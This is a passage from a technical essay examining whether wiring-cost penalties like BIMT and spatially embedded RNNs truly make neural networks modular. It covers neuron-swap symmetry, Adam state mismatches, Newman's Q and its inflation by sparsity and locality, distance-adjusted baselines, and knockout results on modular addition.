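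Ordering several layers together is harder, because the length of a connection depends on the positions of both its neurons. One could find the best order for each layer in turn, keeping the others fixed, and repeat until nothing improves, but this can also stop short of the best overall order. Suppose two inputs connect one-to-one to two hidden neurons with weight 1, and these connect one-to-one to two neurons in a second hidden layer with weight 3. If both hidden layers are in reverse order, the horizontal wiring cost is 2. Reversing only the first hidden layer raises it to 6, and reversing only the second raises it to 8, but reversing both lowers it to 0.

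In a recurrent layer, the neurons at both ends of a connection belong to the layer being reordered. If π(i) is the position of neuron i and d is the distance between two positions, the total to minimize is

Σ |wᵢⱼ| d(π(i), π(j))

The best position for one neuron now depends on the positions of all the neurons it connects to. Finding the best order is therefore a quadratic assignment problem, which is NP-hard, and no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only as a power of the number of neurons. For the 400 hidden neurons in *Growing Brains*, a search can test all 79,800 possible swaps and still be far from the best order.

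A search like this therefore gives only an upper bound on a network's minimum wiring cost. This affects the missing control, which requires searching for a better neuron order in both an L1 network and a BIMT network. If the BIMT network has had hundreds of rounds of swaps during training and the L1 network gets a brief search at the end, some of the difference between them may come from the unequal searches.

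### Swaps under plain L1

With a permutation-invariant penalty, swapping neurons during training should make no difference to the graph. Consider two copies of a network that train on the same data in the same order, one with swaps and one without. After the first swap, the two copies compute the same function and have the same penalty, and each weight has the same gradient as its counterpart in the other copy. If each weight also receives the same update as its counterpart, the copies still match after the next step, and after every later step. The result is the same as training without swaps and reordering the neurons afterwards.

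The condition about updates matters because many optimizers store information from earlier steps. Adam, the optimizer that Liu and colleagues use, stores two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient. It sets the size of each step by dividing the first average by the square root of the second. These averages have to move with the neuron. Otherwise, each swapped weight is updated using another weight's averages.

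The disturbance could be large. In an extreme case, an important neuron moves to a position where both of Adam's running averages are zero. With Adam's default settings and a constant gradient, a weight's first step after the swap would be about 3.2 times its normal size. The steps would grow to about 6.6 times normal by the twelfth, then gradually shrink. A network trained this way could end up with a different graph from its L1 counterpart, but the difference would come from Adam's mismatched averages, not from any pressure toward short connections.

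Liu and colleagues describe a swap as an exchange of weights and biases, but do not mention Adam's running averages. KindXiaoming's GitHub repository, *Brain-inspired Modular Training (BIMT)*, lists notebooks for six of Liu and colleagues' experiments, but none for the comparison of L1 with and without swaps. The prediction that swaps only relabel an L1 network therefore holds for that comparison only if the swaps also exchanged the averages.

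### Five ways to train one network

That comparison covers five training methods for the regression with two products: no penalty, L1, L1 with distance weighting, L1 with swaps, and BIMT, which combines L1, distance weighting and swaps. Swaps are chosen to reduce the wiring cost, even when the training loss contains only plain L1.

Judging by eye, Liu and colleagues found the L1 network reasonably sparse but not modular. Adding either distance weighting or swaps made it reasonably interpretable, and adding both gave the clearest picture. If the swaps moved the optimizer's averages along with the neurons, the network with L1 and swaps is the L1 network with its neurons in a better order, so any modules visible in its diagram were already in the L1 network but hidden by the order of its neurons.

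The pruning results do not rely on visual judgment. Deleting the smallest parameters first does not depend on neuron order, so an L1 network and a relabelled copy of it must have identical curves of test loss against the number of parameters left.

BIMT and L1 with distance weighting had the best trade-offs, both better than L1 alone. Distance weighting was therefore enough to improve pruning, with or without swaps. This fits Soligo and colleagues' finding that distance weighting raised alignment but swaps did not. However, good pruning means that few weights are important, and those weights may not form modules.

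Under a distance-based weight penalty, swaps could in principle also change the graph. If a swap brings a useful neuron close to the neurons it connects to, weights that would have shrunk to zero may stay nonzero. Soligo and colleagues say the purpose of moving neurons is to let the network keep the weights that matter most for performance at a lower relative penalty. The graph changes during the training steps after the swap, so a swap at the very end of training cannot have this effect.

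*KAN 2.0* (2024) applies swaps to networks that have already been trained. Some are ordinary fully connected networks, and others are Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs), which learn a function for each connection instead of a single weight. In one task, each output is the parity of one of several small sets of inputs. The swaps revealed modules in both kinds of network, though in the KAN they were visible even before the swaps. In the other task, a hierarchy of majority votes, swaps worked for the KAN but not for the ordinary network.

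These swaps took place after training, so the modules they revealed must have existed already. The failure to find modules in the ordinary network is harder to interpret, because the network may have had no clear modules or the search may have missed the order that would have made them visible. A modularity measure that doesn't depend on neuron order could distinguish these explanations.

### Why gradient descent leaves long connections

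Without swaps, a neuron's function can move to a new position only if another neuron gradually takes it over. In *Growing Brains*, Liu and colleagues warn that without swaps, a network that already performs well but has long connections will change little and so keep those connections. This is due to the shape of the L1 penalty.

A ReLU neuron's contribution can be moved gradually from position p to an unused neuron at position q, whose weights are all zero, without changing the prediction loss. Because σ(ax) = aσ(x) for any a ≥ 0, a copy of the neuron with a times the incoming weights and bias, and c times the outgoing weights, contributes ac times the original output. A share s of the contribution moves to q when ac = 1 − s for the copy at p and ac = s for the copy at q. The two copies' contributions add up to the original, so the prediction loss stays constant as s goes from 0 to 1.

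The penalty does not stay constant. Let I be the cost of the original neuron's incoming weights and bias at a given position, and O the cost of its outgoing weights there. A copy that does a share s of the work costs aI + cO with ac = s. The best choice of a and c makes the two terms equal, which gives

2√(sIO) = √s K, with K = 2√(IO)

K is the lowest cost at which a single neuron at that position can do all the work. Partway through the move, the total cost is

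√(1 − s) K_p + √s K_q

If the two positions are equally good, this rises from K to √2 K at the halfway point, an increase of 41%, and then falls back. In general it peaks at √(K_p² + K_q²), which is always higher than the starting cost K_p. The move therefore begins uphill even if the new position is much better:

| K_q as a share of K_p | Highest cost during the move, relative to K_p | Share transferred at the peak | Share transferred when the cost is back to K_p |
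|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 20% | 64% |
| 0.1 | 1.005 | 1% | 4% |

With a length-weighted L2 penalty, the copy costs a²I + c²O, where I and O now add up squared weights. Its lowest value is sK, so the total during the move is

(1 − s) K_p + s K_q

This is a straight line, which is flat if the positions are equally good and slopes downward if the new one is better.

Gradient descent need not follow this path, but under L1 it cannot avoid the initial rise. If the unused neuron's incoming and outgoing weights grow to a small size ε, its effect on the network's output is proportional to ε², because the signal passes through both sets of weights. The L1 penalty is proportional to ε, so for small enough ε it outweighs the benefit and the neuron remains unused. The same holds for SiLU, the activation function in the formula experiments, since it also outputs zero when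 its input is zero. Under L2, the penalty is also proportional to ε², so a large enough benefit can outweigh it.

A swap avoids the barrier because it moves the whole neuron in one step. When the new position is far better, the barrier is so low that the random fluctuations of training might carry a neuron across it without a swap. Swaps should therefore matter most when the new position is only moderately better.

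A recent theorem depends on the same difference between the penalties. Eshima and Yamada (2026), in *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape*, study networks with one input, one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and an L2 penalty. Such a network needs at most two active neurons, one for positive inputs and one for negative inputs. If it has exactly two neurons and needs both, its optimal solutions are isolated points. If it has one more neuron than it needs, the set of optimal solutions is connected, so a continuous path of optimal solutions leads from any neuron order to any other. They construct such a path with weights proportional to √(1 − s) and √s, which is the transfer described above.

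The theorem does not carry over to an L1 penalty. Write uᵢ and ωᵢ for the incoming and outgoing weights of the neurons that respond to positive inputs. They must supply some total strength Σ|uᵢωᵢ|, and their L1 penalty satisfies

Σ (|uᵢ| + |ωᵢ|) ≥ 2 Σ √|uᵢωᵢ| ≥ 2 √(Σ |uᵢωᵢ|)

The last two expressions are equal only if a single neuron does the whole computation. Any split between two neurons is therefore worse than the optimum, and solutions with different neuron orders stay separate however many unused neurons the network has. BIMT's penalty is a form of L1, so BIMT still needs swaps even when the network has unused neurons.

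### Lower cost without shorter connections

Wiring cost can fall because weights shrink, so a lower cost does not prove that connections have become shorter. In a ReLU network, for example, a neuron might have incoming connections that cost 9 and outgoing connections that cost 1. Dividing its incoming weights and bias by 3 and multiplying its outgoing weights by 3 lowers the total cost from 10 to 6 without changing the function the network computes or the length of any connection.

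With normalization layers, reductions in the penalty have no such limit. These layers, which are common in modern networks, rescale the values they receive to a standard spread. If all the weights and biases that feed one shrink to a tenth of their size, its output stays practically the same, but the penalty on those weights falls by 90%. Training can keep shrinking them almost indefinitely, so the penalty may approach zero while long and short connections keep exactly the same proportions.

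A better figure to report is the mean length of a connection, weighted by the size of its weight:

mean length = Σ d|w| / Σ |w|

Shrinking all the weights by the same factor does not change the mean length. In the four-neuron example, the horizontal mean length is 1.25 for the fully connected layer and 0.5 for the two-module layer in its best order, whether the weights are 1 or 0.1. Researchers should calculate the mean length separately for each weight matrix, because otherwise a matrix with large weights dominates the average. Rescaling individual neurons can still change how much each connection counts towards the average, so researchers should first bring the neurons to a common scale.

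Mean length still depends on neuron order, so comparing BIMT with L1 fairly would again require running the same search on both networks first.

### Reorderings in a transformer

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, allow fewer reorderings. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, or piece of text. Each block of the network reads this list, called the residual stream, and adds its own output to it. Liu and colleagues apply BIMT to every trainable matrix, including those that turn tokens into lists and lists into predictions. The following reorderings leave the function unchanged:

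- **The residual stream** can have any order, but it must be the same order throughout the network, because every block adds its output to the same list.
- **The hidden neurons of a fully connected block** can have any order, independently of other blocks.
- **The neurons of an attention head** can trade places only within that head. Heads are the parts of an attention block that work independently and decide which earlier tokens to draw on. Each compares two lists, the query and the key, entry by entry, so these two must have the same order.
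- **Whole heads** in the same attention block can trade places.

In models with rotary position embeddings, the entries within query and key vectors cannot be swapped either. These embeddings encode a token's position by rotating pairs of entries, each pair at its own speed, so a swap would change the function the model computes.

The shared order makes short wiring harder to achieve. In a feedforward network, a neuron can be placed near its partners in the adjacent layers, and other layers can be arranged quite differently. But an entry in the residual stream has one position, which must suit every block that reads or changes it. GPT-2 small has 24 of these blocks and 768 entries in the stream. If everything else stays in place, finding the best order for the stream is still a linear assignment problem, because no trainable weight directly connects two entries. The penalty for each position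 must include an entry's connections to all the blocks.

Neurons can be reordered even when a network uses normalization. LayerNorm, the usual kind in transformers, subtracts the mean of a list of activations and divides by their standard deviation, and neither depends on the order of the activations. Any scale or offset that belongs to a neuron can move with it. Liu and colleagues removed LayerNorm from their transformer because they considered it at odds with sparsity. Removing it also prevented training from lowering the wiring cost by shrinking all the weights that feed a normalization layer. They report that their small transformer worked fine without it, and leave a more principled solution to future research.

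That transformer had two layers, one head per layer and 32 entries in its residual stream. With k = 30, the swap rule treated nearly all of those entries as important. The recurrent network in *Growing Brains* was larger, with 400 hidden neurons and 160,000 weights between them. Liu and colleagues raised the possibility of fine-tuning large language models with BIMT but did not try it.

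## Are the networks more modular when neuron order is ignored?

A network trained with a wiring cost may look modular only because of how its neurons are ordered. Newman modularity, Q, does not depend on that order. But Q can be high because the network has few connections left, or because most of them are short, even when no group of neurons stands apart from the rest. Showing that wiring costs create modules therefore requires both a higher Q than L1 networks have and evidence that neither sparsity nor locality explains the difference.

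### BIMT's Q scores

Liu and colleagues submitted their paper to the journal *Entropy* in November 2023, and published Q scores for BIMT because a reviewer asked for them. The reviewer found the definition of modularity unclear, doubted that some of the networks had modules, asked how many modules there were and how strong they were, and suggested Newman's method. Liu and colleagues used the NetworkX software package to calculate Q for networks trained with no penalty, with L1 and with BIMT, and averaged the results over five random seeds. BIMT had the highest Q in every task, and it kept this advantage even though scores varied between seeds.

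This is good evidence that BIMT's modules don't come only from the order of its neurons. If BIMT had only reordered an L1 network's neurons, the two networks would have had the same Q. However, Q alone doesn't give the number of modules, which the reviewer asked about, and two networks with the same Q can have quite different groups.

When the same reviewer asked about the loss of accuracy, Liu and colleagues replied that BIMT encourages both sparsity and modularity, so they could not tell which caused it. Their article says that further studies will need "careful disentanglement of network sparsity and modularity". This is just as necessary for interpreting the Q scores, because sparse networks tend to have a high Q however their connections are arranged.

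BIMT may well have produced sparser networks than L1 in this comparison. Liu and colleagues suggest setting the layer width A to 0 to remove the effect of distance. With their settings for formulas, A = 2 and v = 0.1, the average connection between two layers of equal size has a horizontal length of about 0.67 at the start of training, so the average BIMT penalty is about 0.77 per unit of weight. With A = 0 and the same λ, the penalty is only 0.1, so an L1 baseline set up this way would have a penalty almost eight times weaker on average. A fair comparison would adjust λ until the two networks had similar numbers of connections, or similar accuracy.

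Another reviewer worried that training runs would differ more as networks grew, making it unlikely that researchers could find a typical modular structure. Liu and colleagues answered that theory must first establish which networks are equivalent, so that researchers can tell superficial differences from fundamental ones. Permutation symmetry is one such equivalence, and matching the neurons of two runs could show whether they differ only in neuron order.

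### High Q from few connections

The layer with four inputs and four hidden neurons shows how sparsity inflates Q. Its two separate modules, with eight connections in all, give it a Q of 0.5. Now suppose that only four connections remain and that they pair each input with a different hidden neuron, chosen at random. Each pair is a group of its own, with one quarter of the total weight, so

Q = 4 × [1/4 − (2/8)²] = 0.75

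The random pairing beats the layer with real modules. With 50 inputs and 50 hidden neurons, it would score 0.98.

Larger random graphs also have a high Q, as Guimerà and colleagues pointed out in 2004. Q subtracts the weight expected inside the groups by chance, but this correction is right only for groups chosen in advance. A search tries many divisions and keeps the one with the highest Q, so accidental clumps raise the result. In a random graph of 100 neurons with an average of ten connections each, the best division typically has a Q of about 0.3, which is often taken as a sign of real modules. With an average of three connections each, the best Q is above 0.5.

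BIMT's higher Q could come from creating modules or from deleting more connections. Running the same search on equally sparse random networks and comparing the results would help distinguish these explanations. Filan and colleagues used weight shuffles to make this kind of comparison for n-cut, and the same method would work for Q.

### Q in spatially embedded recurrent networks

Recurrent networks allow a larger comparison. Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues introduced the spatially embedded recurrent neural network, or seRNN, in 2023. The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *AI system self organises to develop features of brains of complex organisms* (2023) describes it as a very simplified model of the brain that developed some of the brain's key characteristics under physical constraints. Its penalty multiplies each weight by two factors:

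Σ |wᵢⱼ| dᵢⱼ cᵢⱼ

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two neurons and cᵢⱼ is their communicability, a measure of how easily signals can pass between them by any route. The matrix of communicabilities is

C = exp(S^(−1/2) W S^(−1/2))

where S is a diagonal matrix with each neuron's total connection weight. The exponential adds up all the routes between two neurons and divides the contribution of a route with k steps by k!, so long routes count for little. A connection therefore costs more if its two neurons are far apart, or if they already have many other routes between them.

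In the seRNN penalty, only the distances depend on the neurons' positions. Reordering the neurons reorders the weights and the communicability matrix C in the same way, so a penalty of weight times communicability stays the same. An seRNN therefore combines a distance penalty with one that does not depend on neuron order, and either could affect its modules.

Sheeran, Ham and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, compared seRNNs with L1 networks. Each network had 100 hidden neurons, which the seRNNs placed on a 5 by 5 by 4 grid. One set of networks had to remember a goal for ten time steps, then choose whichever of two options was closer to it. For each kind of penalty, they trained 1,000 of these networks at gradually increasing penalty strengths, and they present networks with more than 90% accuracy, where chance is 25%. They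 also trained 100 spiking networks per penalty to recognize spoken digits in English and German, and they present networks with more than 45% accuracy, where chance is 5%.

Q increased during training in both the L1 networks and the seRNNs, but the seRNNs reached higher values on both tasks. The increase under L1 is evidence against the claim that a network needs a position-dependent penalty to become modular. The seRNNs' higher values are evidence that such a penalty produces more modularity. However, the comparison doesn't separate the effects of distance and communicability, and equal penalty strengths need not produce equally sparse networks.

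The eigenvalues of the recurrent weight matrix also don't depend on neuron order, so the change in them confirms that the seRNN penalty affected more than the layout. As the penalty grew stronger, the seRNNs' eigenvalues moved towards the real axis. Sheeran and colleagues think this is because distance is symmetric. The connection from neuron i to neuron j has the same length as the one from j to i, so both tend to remain if the neurons are close, and a symmetric matrix has only real eigenvalues. L1 networks did not change in the same way. But a network can be symmetric without having modules, so this difference can't settle the question about Q.

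### Low entropy does not mean modules

Sheeran and colleagues argue that seRNNs are distinctive because they combine modularity with low entropy. To measure entropy, the researchers convert weights into shares p that add up to 1 and calculate the Shannon entropy from the terms −p log₂ p. Entropy is high if a neuron spreads its weight evenly over many connections and low if it concentrates the weight on a few. The seRNNs ended training with lower entropy than the L1 networks on both tasks. Among the seRNNs, those with higher Q had lower entropy, whereas modular L1 networks had high entropy. Sheeran and colleagues conclude that any network may become modular, but seRNNs reach a much narrower range of modular solutions.

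Entropy has the advantage of not depending on neuron order, but it also doesn't depend on which neurons are connected. A neuron's entropy stays the same if its weights are redistributed among different partners. If each of 100 neurons has nine equal connections, the entropy per neuron is log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, whichever neurons are connected. Yet Q is 0.9 if the connections form ten separate groups of ten, and at best about 0.3 if they are random. Entropy measures how concentrated the weights are, so it is closer to a measure of sparsity than of modularity.

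In the seRNNs, Q rose as the weights became more concentrated, which would also happen if sparsity were inflating Q. The modular L1 networks had more evenly spread weights, so sparsity is less likely to explain their Q. The seRNNs' distinctively low entropy is therefore a reason to compare their Q with that of equally sparse random networks.

Sheeran and colleagues also trained networks with distance or communicability alone. Networks with only the distance factor had the lowest entropy of all, so that factor is probably the main cause of the concentration. In an example seRNN, the correlation between a connection's share of the weight and its length was −0.43 halfway through training and −0.28 at the end. Distance therefore accounted for about 18% of the variation in the shares at the halfway point and 8% at the end. The L1 example had no such correlation, which permutation symmetry guarantees,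 as it did for the neuron shuffles in *Growing Brains*.

### Coordinates from a mouse's brain

*Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*, a preprint of June 2026, takes the seRNN apart in more detail. It uses a dataset that records the positions, connections and activity of neurons in the visual cortex of one mouse. The main experiments have 312 hidden neurons and compare eleven variants of the network, with 20 runs of each on three decision tasks. The variants differ in three respects:

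- **Starting weights** are either random or based on how strongly the activity of pairs of mouse neurons was correlated. In a third version, the researchers permuted the weights based on activity.
- **Coordinates** are either those of the mouse neurons or random places on an artificial grid. One variant has plain L1 and no coordinates.
- **Communicability** is absent, multiplies the penalty as in an seRNN, or enters through a separate term. That term pushes the network's communicability values towards the distribution found in the mouse's wiring, and the rest of the penalty is then an ordinary wiring cost.

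The variants that say most about modularity are these, with accuracy on the second and third tasks, where guessing gives 0.50:

| Starting weights | Coordinates | Communicability | Accuracy, task 2 | Accuracy, task 3 | Entropy | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mouse activity | mouse | in the penalty | 0.865 | 0.948 | 0.6–1.5 | 0.4–0.5 |
| mouse activity, permuted | mouse | in the penalty | 0.866 | 0.951 | 0.6–1.5 | 0.4–0.5 |
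| random | mouse | in the penalty | 0.812 | 0.939 | 3–6 | 0.4–0.5 |
| mouse activity | mouse | separate term | 0.880 | 0.951 | 0.02–0.6 | much lower |
| random | none | none | about 0.50 | about 0.50 | 3–6 | about 0.1 |

The networks in the last row have a low Q, but they never learned the second and third tasks. Their difference from the other rows could be due to that failure as much as to the penalty.

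The first and fourth rows make a better comparison because they have the same coordinates, the same kind of starting weights and nearly the same accuracy. The fourth has lower entropy but much lower Q. The third row has high entropy and high Q, so low entropy doesn't guarantee high modularity and isn't required for it. The fourth row is also a problem for the argument from brains, because its penalty includes a true wiring cost but the network did not become strongly modular. The three variants with the highest Q all have communicability as well as distance in the penalty.

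How the researchers calculated Q may explain part of this. They kept the strongest 10% of connections, counted each as 1, ignored direction and searched for the best division into modules. This gives every variant about the same number of connections, so differences in sparsity matter less. A random graph of this size and density would have a Q of roughly 0.1 to 0.15, so the scores of 0.4 to 0.5 are well above chance and the score of 0.1 is about at chance. But 312 neurons have 97,032 connections between them, so the strongest 10% are about 9,700. If a network relies on only a few hundred, most of the connections in the calculation are almost zero, yet they count as much as the strong ones. This is a risk for the fourth variant because its weights are concentrated, and its low Q could partly come from connections that hardly affect the network. Calculating Q from the full weights would test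 this.

The entropy scores are not comparable with those of Sheeran and colleagues either. The preprint calculates the entropy of the distribution of weight values. If all the weights are equal, that distribution is a single spike, so its entropy is at its minimum, while Sheeran and colleagues' measure is at its maximum.

The permuted starting weights help show whether it matters which neuron has which position. They did not perform significantly differently from the original weights, and they led to a similar Q. The preprint describes the permutation both as breaking the link between weights and positions and as disrupting the assignment of weights to pairs of neurons. The first description fits shuffling the neurons, and the second fits shuffling the weights, which would destroy the graph. In a separate test, performance clearly declined when the researchers drew new starting weights from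 the same distribution. That suggests the arrangement of the weights matters, which is easier to reconcile with shuffling the neurons. If the neurons were shuffled, the networks benefited from the graph of the mouse's activity but did not need each neuron to start in its proper place.

With communicability in the penalty and random starting weights, networks with mouse coordinates scored 0.812 and 0.939 on the second and third tasks, while those with grid coordinates stayed at about 0.50. Because the neurons start out interchangeable, this advantage must come from the set of distances as a whole, not from which neuron is at which position. One possible explanation is that the average distance differed between the two sets of coordinates, which would have changed the strength of the penalty, since λ was 0.3 for every variant.

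### A ring without modules

Sparsity is easier to control for than locality. Consider 100 neurons in a ring, each connected only to its two neighbours, with all weights equal to 1. Cutting the ring into ten segments of ten neurons removes 10 of its 100 connections, and each segment has a tenth of the total degree, so

Q = 1 − 1/10 − 10/100 = 0.8

This is the highest Q for any division into equal segments, and it is close to the maximum of 1. Yet no neuron on the ring differs from any other, so Q would be the same if every segment began one neuron further along. Q is even higher for larger rings, such as 0.9 for 400 neurons in 20 segments.

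A penalty on long connections pushes a network towards this kind of graph. A weight shuffle would not reveal the problem, because it would scatter the connections and destroy the ring's regular pattern. The ring would probably score higher than its shuffled copies and so pass the test, even though it has no modules.

Researchers could check existing BIMT networks and seRNNs for distinct modules without using neuron coordinates or training anything new. They would repeat the search for the best division several times, listing the neurons in a different random order each time. If a network has distinct modules, the search should group the same neurons together every time. On the ring, however, it can return any of ten equally good divisions into segments of ten.

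### Baselines that allow for distance

Another solution is to change the baseline in Q. Newman's baseline depends only on the neurons' degrees, so it predicts as many connections between distant neurons as between close ones. In 2011, Expert and colleagues proposed a baseline that takes distance into account. The expected weight between i and j becomes

Pᵢⱼ = NᵢNⱼ f(dᵢⱼ)

where Nᵢ is the importance of neuron i, such as its degree, and f(d) comes from the network itself. To find f(d), add up the weights between all pairs at distance d and divide by the sum of NᵢNⱼ over the same pairs. A group then scores well only if its neurons are more strongly connected than other neurons the same distance apart. Expert and colleagues applied the method to mobile phone calls in Belgium and found groups that largely followed the country's language divide.

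On the uniform ring, every pair at distance 1 has a weight of 1 and every other pair has a weight of 0. The baseline predicts exactly these weights, so every division scores 0. The next table also includes rings with real boundaries, where the ten connections between segments are weaker or missing. All neurons have the same importance in the adjusted score:

| Connections between segments | Where the ring is cut | Q | Distance-adjusted Q |
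|---|---|---|---|
| weight 1 | anywhere | 0.80 | 0 |
| weight 0.1 | at the weak connections | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| weight 0.1 | one neuron further along | 0.79 | −0.01 |
| none | at the gaps | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The adjusted score distinguishes real boundaries from arbitrary ones. But it reaches only 0.10 when the ten segments are completely separate, because distance already predicts most of the connections inside them. In a network whose modules are compact patches, which BIMT is designed to produce, much of the evidence for modules is also evidence for locality, and this baseline removes both. A low adjusted score therefore doesn't mean that a network has no modules. The score has to be compared with those of other divisions, or of random networks with the same relation between weight and distance.

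Another drawback of the adjusted score is that it depends on neuron order. The order is random in an L1 network, so weight is unrelated to distance. If degree is the measure of importance, the baseline of Expert and colleagues is then nearly the same as Newman's. An L1 network with a ring hidden by its neuron order would therefore keep its high score, while a BIMT network with the same ring laid out in order would score close to zero. To treat the two alike, a researcher would first have to reorder both, which the missing control for *Growing Brains* also requires.

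Neuroscientists have used similar corrections on brains. In 2017, for instance, Betzel and colleagues accounted for the cost of wiring when they looked for modules in human brain networks. Sheeran and colleagues cite that work but calculated Q with the usual baseline, as did the researchers who used the mouse data.

### Retraining with a different geometry

A researcher can also change the geometry and retrain the networks. Beyh, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology*, using recurrent networks whose 100 hidden neurons stand for regions of the left half of the human brain. The networks learned a memory task under a penalty that favors smaller weights between more distant regions. Beyh and colleagues compared the networks' activity with brain scans of people performing a different memory task. As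 a control, they trained 200 networks with a permuted geometry that was equally smooth but no longer matched the brain.

On average, the networks with the true geometry predicted the scans 5.5 standard deviations better than a random baseline, compared with 3.4 for the networks with permuted geometries. So smoothness alone explained only part of the match. This control concerns the match with brain activity, not Q.

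Permuting the positions could make a difference here because the neurons were not interchangeable. Only 14 visual regions received inputs, only 27 other regions produced outputs, and the comparison with the scans was made region by region. In the seRNNs of Sheeran and colleagues, by contrast, every hidden neuron receives inputs and contributes to the output, so permuting their positions before training would only relabel the neurons, and the retrained networks would have the same Q on average.

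Beyh and colleagues also report some results that do not depend on neuron order. They excluded the input and output regions, because restricting where signals enter and leave divides the network into three parts whatever the penalty. Among the remaining 59 neurons, clustering increased as the networks learned the task and stayed high. Clustering also increased in networks with the same inputs and outputs and an ordinary L2 penalty, but it largely disappeared once those networks had mastered the task. The geometry therefore seems to have preserved local groups that training would otherwise have dissolved. However, a ring in which each neuron connects to several neighbours on either side is also highly clustered, so the clustering could again reflect locality rather than modularity.

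The networks only partly followed the geometry. The similarity between their weights and the brain's distances rose early in training and then fell as accuracy improved, much as the correlation with distance weakened in the example from Sheeran and colleagues. Some long connections also developed despite the penalty. Locality alone would not produce these connections, so the task must have influenced the graph too.

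For BIMT and seRNNs, scrambling the distances would be a more useful control than permuting the positions. Training would use the same multipliers but assign them to pairs of neurons at random. The penalty would start out equally strong and would still depend on position, but it would no longer correspond to any space. In real space, two neurons that are both close to a third cannot be far from each other, but after scrambling they could be. If Q stayed as high as before, sparsity or the unequal penalties would explain it without geometry. If Q fell, geometry would be responsible, and repeated searches for the best division could then help distinguish modules from a ring.

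## Do the modules do separate work, and do they return after retraining?

A group of neurons can stand out clearly in the connection graph without doing a recognizable part of the task. Suppose a network must output its input x. One group computes x + x³, another computes −x³, and their results are added only at the output. The graph has two clear groups, but the task doesn't involve x³, which one group introduces and the other cancels.

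A knockout, which removes a group and measures how much worse the network performs, would not reveal this. Without the second group the output is x + x³, which is off by 1 at x = 1, so the group looks essential. Knockouts can also miss groups that do real work. If two groups detect the same pen stroke and either one is enough, removing one doesn't change the network's performance. A knockout tests whether the rest of the network performs well without a group, but doesn't show what the group computes.

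Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, describe an ideal modular network in which each group of neurons performs a single necessary sub-task that no other group performs. Removing a group should then hurt performance (they call this importance), and the neurons in a group should respond to related features of the input (coherence).

### Strong groups with little specialization

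Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, fixed the graph themselves to test how well it predicts function. They built recurrent networks from two densely connected modules of 25 neurons and showed each module its own handwritten digit. The network had to name one digit if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise. Each module could therefore recognize its own digit and needed only one bit from the other module, indicating whether that module's digit was odd.

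If a fraction p of the possible connections between the modules exists, then

Q = (1 − p)/(2(1 + p))

Q has a maximum of 0.5, when there are no connections between modules (p = 0). Béna and Goodman measured specialization in three ways: how well a small added network could read each digit from a module's activity, the effect of removing a module, and how similar a module's activity stayed when only the other digit changed. All three measures were low even at Q above 0.4, where about 11% of the connections between modules are still present, and rose sharply only near the maximum.

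*Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021), an earlier version with 100 neurons per module, reported that two of the three measures began to rise only above Q = 0.49. Specialization also depended on the task. In the 2025 experiments, it disappeared when the two digits were usually the same, since either module could then perform adequately using only information about its own digit.

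These Q values don't apply directly to BIMT, whose modular addition networks averaged 0.54, because the maximum Q depends on the number of groups. BIMT training also determines which connections remain, so the few between modules may be ones the task needs. Still, the experiments show that a high Q doesn't prove specialization.

### Comparing groups with random ones

Hod and colleagues used spectral clustering to find groups of neurons in networks trained without a wiring cost, then split any group that spanned several layers. Removing any set of neurons usually does some damage, so they compared the damage from removing each group with that from removing 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

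Their first measure, the Fisher statistic, is the average of −log p over all groups, where p is a group's rank among its random counterparts and a low p means that removing it did more damage. It is about 0.98 if the groups are no different from random ones, and a few exceptionally important groups can raise it. The second measure describes the typical group. If x is the damage from removing the group and μ the average damage from removing its random counterparts, it is the average of 2x/(x + μ), so 1 means no difference. The last column applies the same formula to the gap between the worst-affected and least-affected class of images. These are the results for groups based on the weights of the whole network:

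| Network and images | Fisher statistic | Typical damage | Typical gap between classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 2.13 | 1.12 | 0.70 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.29 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.79 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

All five networks had more highly important groups than chance would produce. But in three of them, removing the typical group did less damage than removing a random one, and in VGG on CIFAR-10 it did only about half as much. Removing the real groups also affected the classes more evenly than removing random groups did, so the groups did not specialize in particular classes. Hod and colleagues found better evidence of coherence when they generated images to excite a whole group at once. This usually worked better for the real groups than for random ones.

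### Three modules that add

The main knockout experiment on BIMT uses addition modulo 59, in which sums start again at 0 after 58. Liu and colleagues gave each of the 59 inputs an embedding, a list of 32 trainable numbers, and fed two embeddings into a network with two hidden layers. They trained it on 80% of the pairs. The trained network looked like a tree with three roots, which they call modules A, B and C. In A and B the embeddings lie on a circle, and in C they form a bow tie in three dimensions.

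With all three modules, the network was 100% accurate. Its accuracy fell to 15.25% without A, 29.33% without B and 33.67% without C. These percentages correspond to 531, 1,021 and 1,172 correct answers out of all 3,481 pairs, so the evaluation probably included the training pairs. Random guessing would be 1.7% accurate.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the modules cooperate in a way similar to majority voting, where the votes correct each other's errors, but the accuracies after the knockouts are too low for a literal majority vote. If each module had one vote and the network were always right, at least two modules would be right about every pair. Removing the third would leave those two in agreement, so the network would still get each pair right in at least one of the three knockouts. The three accuracies would then add up to at least 100%, rather than the observed 78.25%.

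A sum of scores fits better. Suppose a module's embeddings go around the circle k times as the input runs from 0 to 58, and the module gives each possible answer c the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59)

The correct answer always gets the highest score, 1. With k = 1, however, the answers next to it get 0.994, so a slight distortion could put one of them ahead. Adding modules with other values of k widens the lead. Take k = 1, 8 and 21 as an example:

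| Modules present | Lead of the correct answer | Distance to the closest rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 8 and 21 | 0.91 | 8 |
| 1 and 8 | 0.32 | 7 |
| 1 and 21 | 0.14 | 3 |
| 8 and 21 | 0.20 | 14 |

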